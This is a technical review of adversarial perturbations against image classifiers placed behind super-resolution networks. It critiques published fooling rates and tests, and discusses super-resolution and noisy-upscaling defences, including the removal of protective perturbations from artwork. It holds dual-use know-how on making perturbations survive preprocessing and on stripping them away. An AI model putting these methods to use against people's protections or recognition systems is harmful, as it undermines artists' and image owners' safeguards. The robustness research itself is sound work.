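Another problem is that the RCAN fooling rates fall by about 9 to 11 points in all four columns when the budget rises from 0.02 to 0.03. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) advises checking that success rises with the budget, because a larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does. A single step of the sign method can overshoot, so an occasional reversal on one picture is normal, but a drop this large across hundreds of pictures needs an explanation. The real and ideal pictures for RCAN are also more similar at 0.03 (22.69 dB) than at 0.02 (19.79 dB), so a misprint in one table is unlikely. The runs may have used different images or settings.

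### Why the real setting can win

Rajabi and colleagues suggest that the network's errors cancel part of the perturbation in the ideal setting. More precisely, δ was suited to the HR original rather than to the enlargement, which has different textures and edges. They computed δ from the gradient at the original and did not recompute it for the enlargement.

Let g be the gradient of the classifier's loss at the clean enlargement. Adding δ raises the loss by about g · δ, which is at most ε · Σ|gᵢ|, when every entry of δ has the same sign as the matching entry of g. Suppose the signs agree only on pixels that hold a share q of the total Σ|gᵢ|. The rise is then

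g · δ = ε · (2q − 1) · Σ|gᵢ|

The perturbation achieves a fifth of the possible effect if q is 0.6, and none if q is 0.5. Nobody has published q for these pictures. It is probably well below 1 for CAR ×4, since ResNet101 failed to recognise most of its clean enlargements.

The real setting has the same handicap, since it uses the same δ, but it also gains from amplification. The published similarity scores allow an estimate of this gain. For CAR ×4 at ε = 0.01, the similarity between the real and ideal pictures is 29.41 dB, which corresponds to a typical difference of 8.6 grey levels. The ideal picture lies at most 2.6 levels from the clean enlargement, so the real one must lie at least 6 levels from it, more than twice as far. At ε = 0.05 the same subtraction gives at least 13 levels, slightly more than the full budget of 12.8. These figures are rough because they treat an average of decibel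 values as if it described a single picture. They still show that the comparison was unequal, because the "ideal" perturber had to stay within ε at the classifier's input, while the network enlarged the real perturber's change beyond ε.

However, amplification alone cannot explain the results. For RCAN ×2 at ε = 0.01, the real and ideal pictures differ by 24.44 dB, or about 15 levels, so RCAN's output must have changed more than CAR's did. Yet the real setting had no clear advantage with RCAN. One possible reason is that RCAN's clean enlargements were easy to push into a wrong label with any perturbation. At ε = 0.01, the ideal setting fooled ResNet101 on 55.87% of them, compared with 23.96% for CAR at the same scale. If a picture is that close to the decision boundary, both settings will usually change its label.

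### The mismatch between CAR and block averaging

CAR's large effect may depend on how the owner shrank the pictures, since CAR's enlarging network learned to reverse a method other than block averaging. Sun and Chen show that other super-resolution networks can work with CAR's learned shrinking method after training on its output. They do not report how CAR's enlarging network performs on images that another method shrank.

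Older work gives reason to expect problems in the real setting. *Learning a Single Convolutional Super-Resolution Network for Multiple Degradations* (2017) found that the performance of VDSR, a network built for images shrunk by bicubic interpolation, "deteriorates seriously" when the true degradation process is different.

The data from Rajabi and colleagues support the same conclusion. At ε = 0.001, a quarter of a grey level, their CAR ×4 enlargements had a PSNR of 20.22 dB against the perturbed originals, an error of about 25 grey levels. A perturbation that small barely matters, so this is close to CAR's ordinary error. Sun and Chen measured 29.15 dB, or about 9 levels, at ×4 on BSD100 with the matching shrinking method. They used different photographs and compared only brightness, which usually gives a higher score, so the mismatch in shrinking method need not explain the whole gap.

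The learned shrinking method also suggests how a perturbation could grow. An early version stored vertical edges in the LR image as a fine criss-cross pattern, which the enlarging network had learned to turn back into clean edges. Sun and Chen added a penalty that made the LR images smoother but slightly reduced accuracy. An enlarging network trained on such images may still treat small pixel-to-pixel differences as coded detail. The sign method also produces such differences, so CAR could be unusually likely to turn them into visible structure. A simple test would be to repeat the comparison with CAR's own shrinking method and see whether the real setting keeps its lead.

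### What would count as an upper bound

The ideal setting can do worse than the real one, so it is not an upper bound on what a perturber could achieve. Recomputing δ at the clean enlargement would make the ideal setting stronger, because every sign would then match the gradient there. Even then, the real setting could do better, since a super-resolution network can turn a small change in the low-resolution image into an output change far larger than ε.

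The true limit is the highest classifier loss that any LR image within the budget can produce after enlargement. A perturber can search for that image by passing gradients through both networks, as Yin and colleagues did for known pipelines. The search gives only a lower bound, because it may miss the best image, but it optimizes the right quantity. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that an attack used to evaluate a defence should have access to the whole system.

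*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes a related mistake. Researchers often compute perturbations on a plain classifier and then test them on the same classifier with a protective transformation in front. The combination can look robust only because its weaknesses differ from those of the plain classifier. Likewise, a fooling rate of 31% in the ideal setting shows only that CAR's enlargements resist perturbations made for other pictures.

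### Is black-box as good as white-box?

Rajabi and colleagues state in their abstract that black-box perturbations are at least as effective as white-box ones. The table above mostly shows the opposite when the method, budget and pictures are held fixed. ResNet101, the white-box target, has the higher fooling rate in 25 of 30 pairs. One of the other five is a tie, since 26.54% and 26.55% both correspond to 90 images out of 339. In the real setting, the white-box lead averages 9.0 points for CAR ×2, 1.9 for RCAN ×2 and 0.7 for CAR ×4.

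The selection of images makes the black-box results look better than they are. The images were chosen so that ResNet101 labelled every clean enlargement correctly, but they were not checked against ResNet152 in the same way, so its fooling rate includes any images it got wrong without a perturbation. This may be why ResNet152 has the higher fooling rate for CAR ×4 at the smallest budget, where the perturbation causes few errors.

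The evidence for this claim comes from the experiments that perturbed low-resolution images directly, where fooling rates reached 99.7%. Those experiments used a different attack route, a different local model and only ten classes, so they cannot isolate the effect of knowing the classifier.

The single-step sign method also understates the advantage of white-box access. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, one step with a budget of 16 grey levels fooled ResNet-50, the network used to compute the perturbation, on 49.2% of images, and VGG-16, which was not used, on 54.6%. Ten smaller steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. Iteration makes full use of the known network, but the resulting perturbation fits that network too closely to transfer well. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step's gradient into the next, raised the rates to 99.9% and 57.9%. Carlini and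 colleagues accordingly warn against using the single-step method as the only attack in an evaluation.

There is a further gap in the design. The table keeps the perturbation the same and changes the target, whereas a perturber facing a particular target wants to know how much a better source would help. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, use a ratio that answers this:

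normalised transfer = (fooling rate with a perturbation from another system) / (fooling rate with a perturbation from the target itself)

For ResNet152, the ratio's denominator would require perturbations computed on ResNet152, which the study does not report. A ratio near 1 would support the claim in the abstract. But even a high ratio would be weak evidence of transfer to an unrelated classifier, because ResNet101 and ResNet152 share a design and differ mainly in depth.

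The universal pattern from the LR experiments seems to support black-box methods more strongly, because it fooled both ResNets more often than it fooled its own source, VGG-11. The single-step figures for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 show that a target can be fooled more often than the source even without super-resolution, although VGG-16's rate may include images it already misclassified when clean. The universal pattern was also tested under unequal conditions, since VGG-11 read the small image directly and chose among ten classes, while the ResNets read an enlarged version and chose among 1,000. A ResNet that mistakes one breed of dog for another counts as fooled, but VGG-11 could make that mistake only if both breeds were among its ten classes. Restricting the ResNets to the same ten labels would show how much of the difference comes from the longer list.

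### A test that would settle the question

A better comparison would test several conditions on the same images. In the table, n is random noise, δ′ is a perturbation recomputed for the enlarged clean image, and η is a low-resolution perturbation optimised through both networks.

| Condition | The classifier reads | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | SR(shrink(x)) | Removes pictures that fail without a perturbation |
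| Random noise | SR(shrink(x + n)) | Shows how many pictures fail under any disturbance |
| Real | SR(shrink(x + δ)) | Measures what the owner can do |
| Published ideal | SR(shrink(x)) + δ | Takes shrinking and enlarging out of the perturbation's path |
| Recomputed ideal | SR(shrink(x)) + δ′ | Corrects the mismatch between δ and the enlargement |
| Whole pipeline | SR(shrink(x) + η) | Estimates the limit for someone who changes the LR image |

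The clean condition should cover every combination of super-resolution network and classifier tested. Wang, Zheng and colleagues count only inputs that all the systems under comparison handle correctly before the attack. Under this rule, CAR, RCAN and both ResNets would be tested on the same images. These images would be fewer and easier, so the report should also include the rates on all clean images.

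The tester should save each LR image as an ordinary file and reopen it before enlarging it, so that the test includes the rounding to whole grey levels. Wang and colleagues recommend this step for transferred attacks.

In the HR route, block averaging may remove more of the random noise than of a real perturbation, which would make the noise an unfairly weak control. Adding noise to the LR image instead, with the same typical size as the perturbation that remains there, corrects for this. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random draws per image. An image that is misclassified under many of them was already close to the decision boundary, so its misclassification under the perturbation is weak evidence of the perturbation's effect.

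Results at small budgets are easier to interpret, because a large perturbation can spoil the picture for any classifier without exploiting a shared weakness. For this reason, Wang, Zheng and colleagues use four grey levels in their main test. The experiment with CAR includes budgets on either side of that value, 0.01 and 0.02, where the real setting leads by 4 to 17 points at ×4. The lead is 44 points at ε = 0.05, where general damage to the picture may contribute more.

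Testing several super-resolution networks with the same classifier would separate the effect of enlargement from that of the classifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues do this for purifiers, which clean an image before classification. They compute a perturbation through one purifier and test it through another, keeping the classifier fixed. With perturbations of four grey levels, a fairly simple attack transferred to the other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average. Sharing a classifier was not enough to ensure transfer, since perturbations computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones. The same design would suit super-resolution, but the 80.4% does not predict the result there because purifiers are meant to remove perturbations.

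Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that covering every network an unknown operator might use is infeasible, and propose choosing local models by their similarity to the target. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment, which runs the same inputs through two networks and scores, from 0 to 1, how closely the networks agree on which inputs produce similar internal activity. They suggest using at least three local models, and preferably five or more, including one that scores above roughly 0.55 and one below 0.35. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) supports using varied models, because it found that attack success was generally consistent on the network used to compute the perturbation but varied significantly for some transferred attacks.

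This method requires access to the target, so it suits an operator checking their own pipeline. An owner could reverse it by keeping the local model fixed and trying the perturbation on test pipelines that are as different from one another as possible. The lowest fooling rate among them would be a more cautious guide than the average.

### Sampling error and consistency checks

A fooling rate p measured on n pictures has a 95% margin of about

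±1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

For the direct LR attack at ε = 0.01, p is 88.8% and n is 300, which gives a margin of ±3.6 points, so the universal pattern's 92.4% on the same classifier is not clearly better. For CAR ×4 in the real setting on ResNet152 at ε = 0.05, the margin is ±4.6 points, far smaller than the 44-point lead. But at ε = 0.01 the lead is only 15 images out of 339, and two independent samples of that size could easily differ by that much.

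Both settings use the same pictures, so the samples are not independent. Comparing the settings picture by picture is more informative, and Carlini and colleagues recommend this for attacks in general. Let b be the number of pictures fooled only in the real setting and c the number fooled only in the ideal one. If the settings are equally effective, b − c should be within about 2·√(b + c) of zero.

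With RCAN on ResNet101 at ε = 0.03, the attack fooled the classifier on about 25 more pictures in the ideal setting than in the real one. If b is 25 and c is 50, the limit is about 17, and the difference is probably genuine. If b is 100 and c is 125, the limit is 30, and chance could explain the difference. The published totals fit both cases, so the study would need to report b and c to settle the question. Neither formula accounts for uncertainty from the choice of networks. Testing more photographs would narrow the margin for CAR but would not show how a different super-resolution network behaves.

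In the results for direct LR attacks, one row is labelled 0.15 where the text gives 0.015. Its similarity scores for the LR images are identical to those in the row for 0.02, including a PSNR of 34.07 dB. A full step of 0.015 should give about 36.5 dB, so someone probably copied those scores from the wrong row. The PSNR after enlargement, 27.24 dB, is between the 30.34 dB at 0.01 and the 25.02 dB at 0.02, as expected for a budget of 0.015, so the row's fooling rate of 90% is probably correct. Four of the six fooling rates in the same table, including the 88.8%, do not correspond to a whole number of pictures out of 300, so the sample was probably a slightly different size.

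## Whether super-resolution removes a perturbation or passes it on

Some researchers enlarge images to remove perturbations, but those that Rajabi and colleagues made survived enlargement. In 2022 the group wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had investigated how super-resolution affects adversarial perturbations. However, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues had already reported in *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) that super-resolution restored the correct label of most perturbed images. The two groups worked under different conditions, which explains much of the apparent contradiction.

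### Cleaning a full-size image

Mustafa and colleagues remove some noise from a full-size perturbed photograph, enlarge it ×2 with EDSR and pass the result to the classifier. Neither network needs retraining.

The noise removal uses wavelets, which split a picture into bands of coarser and finer detail. Each band is a set of numbers called coefficients. Real edges produce a few large coefficients, while noise spreads over many small ones. The method moves each coefficient w towards zero by a threshold t, and sets it to zero if it is smaller than t:

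D(w, t) = max(0, 1 − t/|w|) · w

With a threshold of 3, a coefficient of 40 becomes 37 and one of 2 becomes 0. Each band has its own threshold:

t = σ_ρ² / σ_x

Here σ_ρ is the assumed noise level, set to 0.04, and σ_x is the estimated spread of the clean picture's coefficients in that band. A band with strong detail (σ_x = 0.16) gets a threshold of 0.01, and one with faint detail (σ_x = 0.02) gets 0.08. The method therefore removes little from textured pictures, so a perturbation is more likely to survive in them than in smooth ones.

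They explain the effect of enlargement by proposing that natural images occupy a small region, or manifold, among all possible arrangements of pixels, and that a perturbation pushes an image out of that region. A super-resolution network has learned to produce natural images, so it brings the image back, and the high-frequency detail it adds disrupts the perturbation's pattern. To test this, they trained a detector to tell clean images from perturbed ones, which it did with 99.6% accuracy. It then labelled about 91% of the super-resolved images as clean. This shows that enlargement removed the traces the detector had learned to find, but it doesn't prove that the resulting images were natural.

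The next table gives the accuracy of Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, on 5,000 images that it labelled correctly before the attack. The attacker knew the classifier but not the cleaning step.

| Attack | No cleaning | Denoising only | Super-resolution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| One sign step, 2 grey levels | 31.7% | 57.3% | 92.6% | 94.2% |
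| One sign step, 10 grey levels | 30.5% | 32.7% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.8% | 76.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Iterated, with random resizing | 1.4% | 18.3% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
| The same, with momentum | 0.6% | 5.8% | 27.1% | 31.7% |

These were strong results for 2019. The best of four earlier cleaning methods reached 58.9% against the ten-level sign step and 21.9% against the last attack in the table. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and its perturbations rarely survived. The perturbations that survived best came from attacks using DIM, the random resizing and padding introduced earlier, so they had to work at several sizes.

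In their tests, denoising added at most 15 percentage points to what super-resolution achieved alone, and usually far less. The lack of a denoising step in Rajabi and colleagues' experiments is therefore unlikely to be the main reason their perturbations survived.

### How much the change of size explains

In this procedure the classifier receives a picture twice as wide and tall as the one on which the perturber computed the perturbation. A perturbation tuned to a classifier's filters at one size may fail at another, whether or not the enlarged picture looks natural. Mustafa and colleagues also tested plain resizing, which helps to separate the effect of the size change from the effect of making the picture look natural. The table compares nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies each pixel into a 2×2 block, with EDSR without denoising. The classifier is again Inception v3, this time on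 1,000 pictures from a 2017 competition.

| Attack | Unchanged | EDSR ×2 | Copying ×2 | Copying ×2, then halving | Halving, then copying ×2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 90.4% | 94.9% | 93.5% | 84.1% |
| One sign step, 2 grey levels | 22.1% | 87.1% | 74.2% | 25.9% | 23.8% |
| One sign step, 10 grey levels | 23.1% | 69.8% | 52.9% | 16.8% | 16.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.3% | 90.5% | 82.5% | 44.4% | 41.2% |
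| Iterated, with random resizing | 1.7% | 48.9% | 36.0% | 5.8% | 3.9% |

Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no natural detail, yet in these four attacks it achieved between 64% and 91% of EDSR's improvement. Most of that benefit disappeared when the image returned to its original size. The super-resolution network itself contributed 8 to 17 points here, but the change of size seems to account for most of the improvement.

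One result in the table needs a different explanation. Copying a pixel into four and then keeping one of the four should return the original picture exactly, but accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack rose from 0.3% to 44.4%. Some other part of the processing must have altered the pictures, perhaps the rounding of pixel values to whole grey levels. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* supports this possibility with its finding that converting images back to ordinary pixel values was enough to defeat about 38% of the perturbations from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Perturbations that only just change the label are easy to destroy by accident, so a high recovery rate against them is weak evidence that a cleaning method works.

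Results at larger scale factors also fit the size explanation. In a test on 500 pictures, Mustafa and colleagues found that raising the scale factor from ×2 to ×4 reduced accuracy from 97.2% to 59.2% on clean images and from 95.8% to 58.9% on images perturbed by Carlini and Wagner's attack. At ×4 the perturbation therefore made almost no difference, but the enlargement caused the classifier to fail on about two pictures in five. They attribute the drop to the high-frequency detail that the network adds. Another possible cause is that the classifier was built for pictures 299 pixels wide but was given pictures four times that width.

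### Comparing the experiments

The next table sets the conditions side by side, using the photograph experiments of Rajabi and colleagues.

| | Mustafa and colleagues | Rajabi and colleagues, HR route | Rajabi and colleagues, LR route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size at which the perturber works | Full size | Full size | 56×56 |
| Step before enlargement | Wavelet denoising | Block averaging | None |
| Super-resolution network | EDSR ×2 | CAR ×2 and ×4, RCAN ×2 | CAR ×4 |
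| Size the classifier reads | Twice its usual size | Its usual size | Its usual size |
| Clean pictures still recognised | 97% | 39% to 86% | 39% in a related test |
| Perturber knows the enlarging network | Not in the main tests | No | No |

The HR route resembles the last column of the resizing table, where the image is shrunk and then restored to the size at which the perturbation was computed. Plain resizing of this kind removed little of the perturbation's effect, and CAR and RCAN also removed little, so the two groups' results agree on this point.

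The LR route is harder to explain, because it produced the highest fooling rates of all even though the perturbation becomes four times coarser between the local classifier and the target. A mismatch in size therefore doesn't always make an attack fail. The second-to-last row of the table probably matters more here. Mustafa and colleagues started from full-size photographs with all their real detail, so the classifier had plenty of evidence for the right label once the perturbation weakened. The ×4 enlargements of thumbnails were probably close to misclassification already, so even a weakened perturbation could be enough.

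The choice of super-resolution network made little difference to cleaning. The GAN-trained SRGAN trailed EDSR by 2.5 to 8.3 points in the tests of Mustafa and colleagues. *Super-Efficient Super Resolution for Fast Adversarial Defense at the Edge* (Bhardwaj, Gope and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by researchers at the chip designer Arm, put JPEG compression before the same denoising and ×2 enlargement and tried much smaller networks. Against a single sign step of eight grey levels, the accuracy of MobileNet-V2, a compact classifier, rose from 3.4% to 17.0% with EDSR, which has 42 million parameters, and to 19.6% with SESR-M2, which has about 10,600. EDSR reproduces high-resolution pictures more accurately, by 1.8 dB in the same study, so it should have cleaned better if cleaning worked mainly by restoring a natural picture.

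In the same figures, the results depend heavily on the classifier. After the full cleaning procedure, MobileNet-V2 still mislabelled about 80% of the pictures. Against another attack, APGD, Bhardwaj and colleagues achieved a best accuracy of 44% with MobileNet-V2, 52% with ResNet-50 and 72% with Inception v3. A researcher who tested only Inception v3 would conclude that enlargement removes most perturbations, but might conclude the opposite after testing only MobileNet-V2.

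None of these studies ran CAR on full-size perturbed photographs, or EDSR on Rajabi and colleagues' thumbnails, so something specific to CAR could still explain part of the difference. Enlarging full-size perturbed photographs with EDSR and shrinking them back to their original size would test more directly whether image size explains the difference.

An owner seldom knows the classifier either. Mustafa and colleagues ran the closest test to this situation. They computed perturbations of eight grey levels on one classifier, cleaned the images and passed them to another, which labelled between 72.8% and 84.7% of them correctly. They give no figures for the same images without cleaning, so poor transfer between the classifiers may explain much of this accuracy. Either way, the owner of a full-size photograph shouldn't expect fooling rates as high as those reported for perturbed thumbnails.

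### When the perturber allows for the cleaning step

In the main experiments on both sides, the attackers knew nothing about the super-resolution network, so attacker knowledge cannot explain why the results differ. It does affect how far an operator can rely on cleaning the images. Mustafa and colleagues repeated their tests on the competition images with an attacker who knew both the denoising and the super-resolution network.

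| Attack | Accuracy, cleaning unknown | Accuracy, cleaning known |
|---|---|---|
| One sign step, 2 grey levels | 87.5% | 60.7% |
| One sign step, 10 grey levels | 70.1% | 36.0% |
| Iterated sign method, 16 grey levels | 90.1% | 30.7% |

The iterated attack changed most when the attacker knew about the cleaning step. Without that knowledge, it was the easiest of the three to undo, because iteration fits a perturbation closely to the network used to compute it. When that network included the cleaning step, the close fit helped the attack.

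These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that the method works equally well against black-box and white-box attacks. The paper also reports that two techniques for attacking defences of this kind failed to break the method, and that one of them lowered accuracy by only 8.9 points at eight grey levels. That technique averages gradients over random transformations, which could add little here because the cleaning procedure contains no randomness. The large drops in accuracy in the table are better evidence of what an informed perturber can do.

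*Adversarial Attack on Semantic Segmentation Preprocessed with Super Resolution* (2022) attacks super-resolution used as a cleaning step before semantic segmentation, which labels each part of a picture, for example as road or pedestrian, rather than the whole. An earlier attack used perturbations that stay inactive until the super-resolution network processes them. The new method, Layered Adversary Generation, repeatedly injects noise into a clean image in a white-box setting. The paper reports that the method works against a segmentation model behind a super-resolution network, with or without resizing and denoising as additional protection.

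It also reports that the attack transfers to other super-resolution models. This suggests that an owner who cannot identify the operator's super-resolution model could use a local one in its place. But the owner usually does not know which model classifies the enlarged image either, so the attack must also transfer to that model.

### Cropping and resizing around the enlargement

A face-recognition system also finds the face, crops the picture around it and resizes the crop. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these steps weaken a perturbation. The tests used 3,000 celebrity portraits of 1,024×1,024 pixels, three attacks, seven face detectors and four methods of shrinking images. The attacker always knew the recognition model, ArcFace, so any weakening came from the preprocessing.

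The attack's success depended heavily on how the face was cropped. One attack, LowKey, succeeded on every image when the perturber and the system used the same detector, but on 22% when the perturber used Centerface and the system used OpenCV's detector. Different detectors crop different regions, which changes the parts of the face that most influence the recognition model. Even using the same detector caused some loss, because the perturbation shifted the region that the detector selected.

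The shrinking method had much less effect. Croft and colleagues compared ArcFace's internal description of each original portrait with that of its perturbed copy, on a scale from 1 (identical) down to −1. For LowKey perturbations made with area averaging, the similarity was −0.59 when the system also used averaging and −0.57 when it used bicubic shrinking. The Oak Ridge researchers had warned of a larger effect, saying that a different interpolation kernel can greatly weaken an attack. The one exception was a second attack, MIM, whose perturbations made with nearest-neighbour shrinking left the similarity at 0.99 under the three other methods. These perturbations barely worked under nearest-neighbour shrinking either (0.87), so the cause may be the attack itself and not the mismatch.

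Croft and colleagues restored much of the attack's success rate by averaging its loss over nine versions of the preprocessing, with five different face crops and four random resizings. LowKey's success rate against OpenCV's detector rose from 66% to 90%. The perturber drew the crops from the same library of detectors that supplied the test systems, so a detector from elsewhere might reduce the success rate more. The size of the perturbations is also uncertain. Croft and colleagues report an average PSNR of about 12.5 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of 60 grey levels and is impossible under their stated budgets of 8 and 12 levels. If the PSNR is right, these perturbations were far too conspicuous for most owners.

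The study didn't include super-resolution, but an operator who enlarges thumbnails of faces will usually crop them too. Rajabi and colleagues did not know how Clarifai preprocessed its images, but their strong, visible face pattern survived both the preprocessing and the enlargement. A fainter perturbation fitted to one crop can be weakened less before it stops working.

### Spoiling the image first, then restoring it

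More recent cleaning methods deliberately damage the image before a diffusion network restores it. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* argues that diffusion networks isolate their output from perturbed pixels better than ordinary super-resolution networks do, but its method also blurs the image first, replacing each pixel with an average of its neighbours. For ImageNet pictures, the average covers the 14 other pixels in a three-by-five window. If the signs of a perturbation vary independently from pixel to pixel, this reduces its typical size by a factor of √14, so four grey levels become about one. ResShift, a diffusion network for super-resolution, then restores detail in 15 steps. The paper calls the blur important because ResShift takes so few steps.

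ResNet-50 correctly labelled 75.3% of clean ImageNet pictures after this treatment, and 69.8% of pictures with perturbations of four grey levels. On CIFAR-10, which contains 32×32 images in ten classes, the figures were 92.5% for clean images and 82.0% against AutoAttack at eight grey levels. The last step resizes each restored picture to suit the classifier, so the recovery does not depend on an unusually large input, as it largely did in 2019. The CIFAR-10 result shows that blurring and restoring can work on very small images, but those classifiers had trained on images of that size and were not classifying enlarged thumbnails.

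The tests against informed perturbers used gradients from the diffusion network but left out the blur, because of how the method implements it. The blur is a simple weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, so a perturber could easily include it in the calculation. The 66.9% reported on ImageNet in these tests may therefore overstate the protection against someone who knows the whole procedure.

Independent evidence comes from research on Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, tools that add perturbations to published artwork so that a generative model trained on it fails to learn the artist's style. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the Stable Diffusion Upscaler, itself a diffusion network, can remove these perturbations. In its experiments, upscaling alone roughly preserved the perturbation, which counts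 against the idea that diffusion is enough to keep a perturbation out of the output. Adding random noise alone did not remove it either, but adding noise and then upscaling removed it with no visible trace.

They explain this "noisy upscaling" by how the upscaler was trained. Its training images contained added noise, and it takes the noise level as a second input. Without added noise, it presumably treats the perturbation as part of the picture and reproduces it. With noise, it has to remove some small variations and keep others. The noise had a strength of 0.1, which is about 13 or 26 grey levels depending on the pixel scale. Mist and Anti-DreamBooth had a perturbation budget of only eight grey levels, so the network was unlikely to distinguish the perturbation from the noise around it.

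To measure the effect, Hönig and colleagues trained a generative model on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists. People then compared the model's images with those of a model trained on unprotected pictures. The figures are the percentage of comparisons in which they judged the first model's images to be of higher quality. A figure of 50% means the protection has no effect, and a figure near 0% means it works almost perfectly.

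| Protection | No countermeasure | Noise only | Noise, then upscaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% | 20.6% | 45.0% |
| Glaze | 22.2% | 29.6% | 39.4% |
| Mist | 9.0% | 21.0% | 42.8% |

Noisy upscaling scored between 41.6% and 44.2% on the question of which image better matched the artist's style. The procedure needs only standard tools and no knowledge of how the protection works. Small details matter, however. Glaze's developers had reported that Glaze resisted a version that used JPEG compression instead of noise, and Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the compression artefacts.

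These protections target the training of a generative model rather than a classifier's label, and the artworks were 512×512 pixels. Noise of that strength would hide much more of a face only 16 pixels wide, so an operator who adds it to thumbnails might make the face unidentifiable while removing the perturbation. For larger images, an owner should assume that an operator who adds noise before enlarging can remove a perturbation that ordinary enlargement would preserve.

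The owner also has to act first. After the study, the developers of Glaze and Mist released new versions, but noisy upscaling still worked on both in tests with one artist's pictures. Glaze 2.1 then specifically targeted noisy upscaling. As Hönig and colleagues point out, such an update does not protect pictures already downloaded, and the operator can keep those copies and try each new cleaning method on them.

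## What the operator can do in response

Besides adding noise before enlargement, the operator has countermeasures ranging from small changes to the image, which have little downside, to retraining the classifier or super-resolution network, which may then do worse on clean pictures.

### Altering the image before or after enlargement

Choi and colleagues tested two quick fixes on EDSR against the eight-level perturbations that had lowered its output to 16.14 dB. The first fix shrinks the low-resolution image by one pixel and resizes it back before enlargement. The new sampling points fall between the old ones, so each new pixel blends neighbouring ones and part of the fine speckle cancels out. This raised the output to 25.01 dB and reduced the typical error from 40 grey levels to 14.

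When the perturbation is computed on a related network, EDSR-baseline, instead of on EDSR itself, EDSR's output scores 24.44 dB. Resizing by one pixel protects EDSR about as well as this mismatch does, probably because it disrupts the perturbation's close fit to EDSR's filters. A perturbation computed on another model never had that fit, so resizing may help less against it, but Choi and colleagues did not test this.

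The second fix, geometric self-ensemble, enlarges eight flipped and rotated copies of the LR image, returns the outputs to the original orientation and averages them. It raised the output to 23.47 dB, an error of 17 levels. If the perturbation had damaged only the copy in the original orientation, averaging would have cut the error to about 5 levels, so it must have considerably damaged the other seven copies too.

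Neither test involved a perturber who expected the fix. Such a perturber could easily include either fix in the calculation, because resizing is a fixed weighted sum of pixels and self-ensemble averages eight outputs.

Self-ensemble takes eight times the computation, while resizing lowers picture quality. In a later paper, *Adversarially Robust Deep Image Super-Resolution using Entropy Regularization*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied a related method, random resizing, to clean LR images. This lowered the PSNR between the output of EDSR's smaller version and the HR originals from 27.54 to 26.32 dB.

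An operator can also filter the enlarged picture before classification. Rajabi and colleagues tried two averaging filters, a median filter and a bilateral filter. The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and the bilateral filter averages only neighbours of similar brightness, which keeps edges sharp. The table shows fooling rates for the stronger of their two perturbations (ε = 6). The unfiltered rates are from their results for an adversarially trained classifier, which appears to be the one they used in the filter test.

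| Filter | CAR ×2 | CAR ×4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 52.2% |
| Median | 44% | 46.3% |
| Bilateral | 41.8% | 43.9% |

The best filter lowered the fooling rate by six to eight percentage points, but no filter lowered it for the weaker perturbation (ε = 3). Rajabi and colleagues do not report how many clean images the filters caused the classifier to mislabel.

The filter may have so little effect because the operator applies it after enlargement. After ×4 enlargement, each LR pixel corresponds to a 4×4 patch, so a filter three pixels wide often stays within one patch and can't average out differences between neighbouring LR pixels. Applying the same filter before enlargement would mix nine LR pixels, but it would also blur the eyes and mouth on a 16-pixel face.

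### Switching to a robust classifier

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist perturbations by showing it perturbed pictures with their correct labels. It looks for the weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation within a budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In each training step, an attack finds a damaging δ for the current weights, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to classify x + δ correctly.

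Rajabi and colleagues used two ready-made ImageNet classifiers of this kind. One was trained against changes of up to eight grey levels in each pixel value, and the other against changes with an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes over the whole picture) of 3. The ε values of 3 and 6 in these experiments appear to be L2 norms too, not per-pixel budgets. Spread evenly over a 224×224 colour picture, changes of those sizes correspond to about two and four grey levels per pixel value and should give PSNRs of about 42.2 and 36.2 dB, close to the 42.06 and 36.17 dB that Rajabi and colleagues measured.

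One-step perturbations computed on ordinary classifiers did not fool the robust classifiers, so Rajabi and colleagues computed new perturbations on the L2 classifier, with 500 steps per picture, and took the HR route through block averaging and CAR. They used only pictures that the robust classifiers labelled correctly both at full size and after shrinking and enlargement. In the next table, "same classifier" means the L2 classifier, and "other classifier" means the one trained against eight-level changes.

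| ε | Network | Same classifier, full size | Same classifier, enlarged | Other classifier, full size | Other classifier, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | CAR ×2 | 33.5% | 31.4% | 12.7% | 27.4% |
| 3 | CAR ×4 | 33.5% | 27.6% | 12.1% | 22.3% |
| 6 | CAR ×2 | 71.5% | 71.6% | 42.8% | 47.7% |
| 6 | CAR ×4 | 71.5% | 63.6% | 45.4% | 52.2% |

According to the abstract, super-resolved perturbations fool robust classifiers more than 71.5% of the time. This figure applies only to the larger perturbation, CAR ×2 and the classifier used to compute the perturbation. For an owner who doesn't know the operator's classifier, the relevant rates are in the last column and range from 22.3% to 52.2%.

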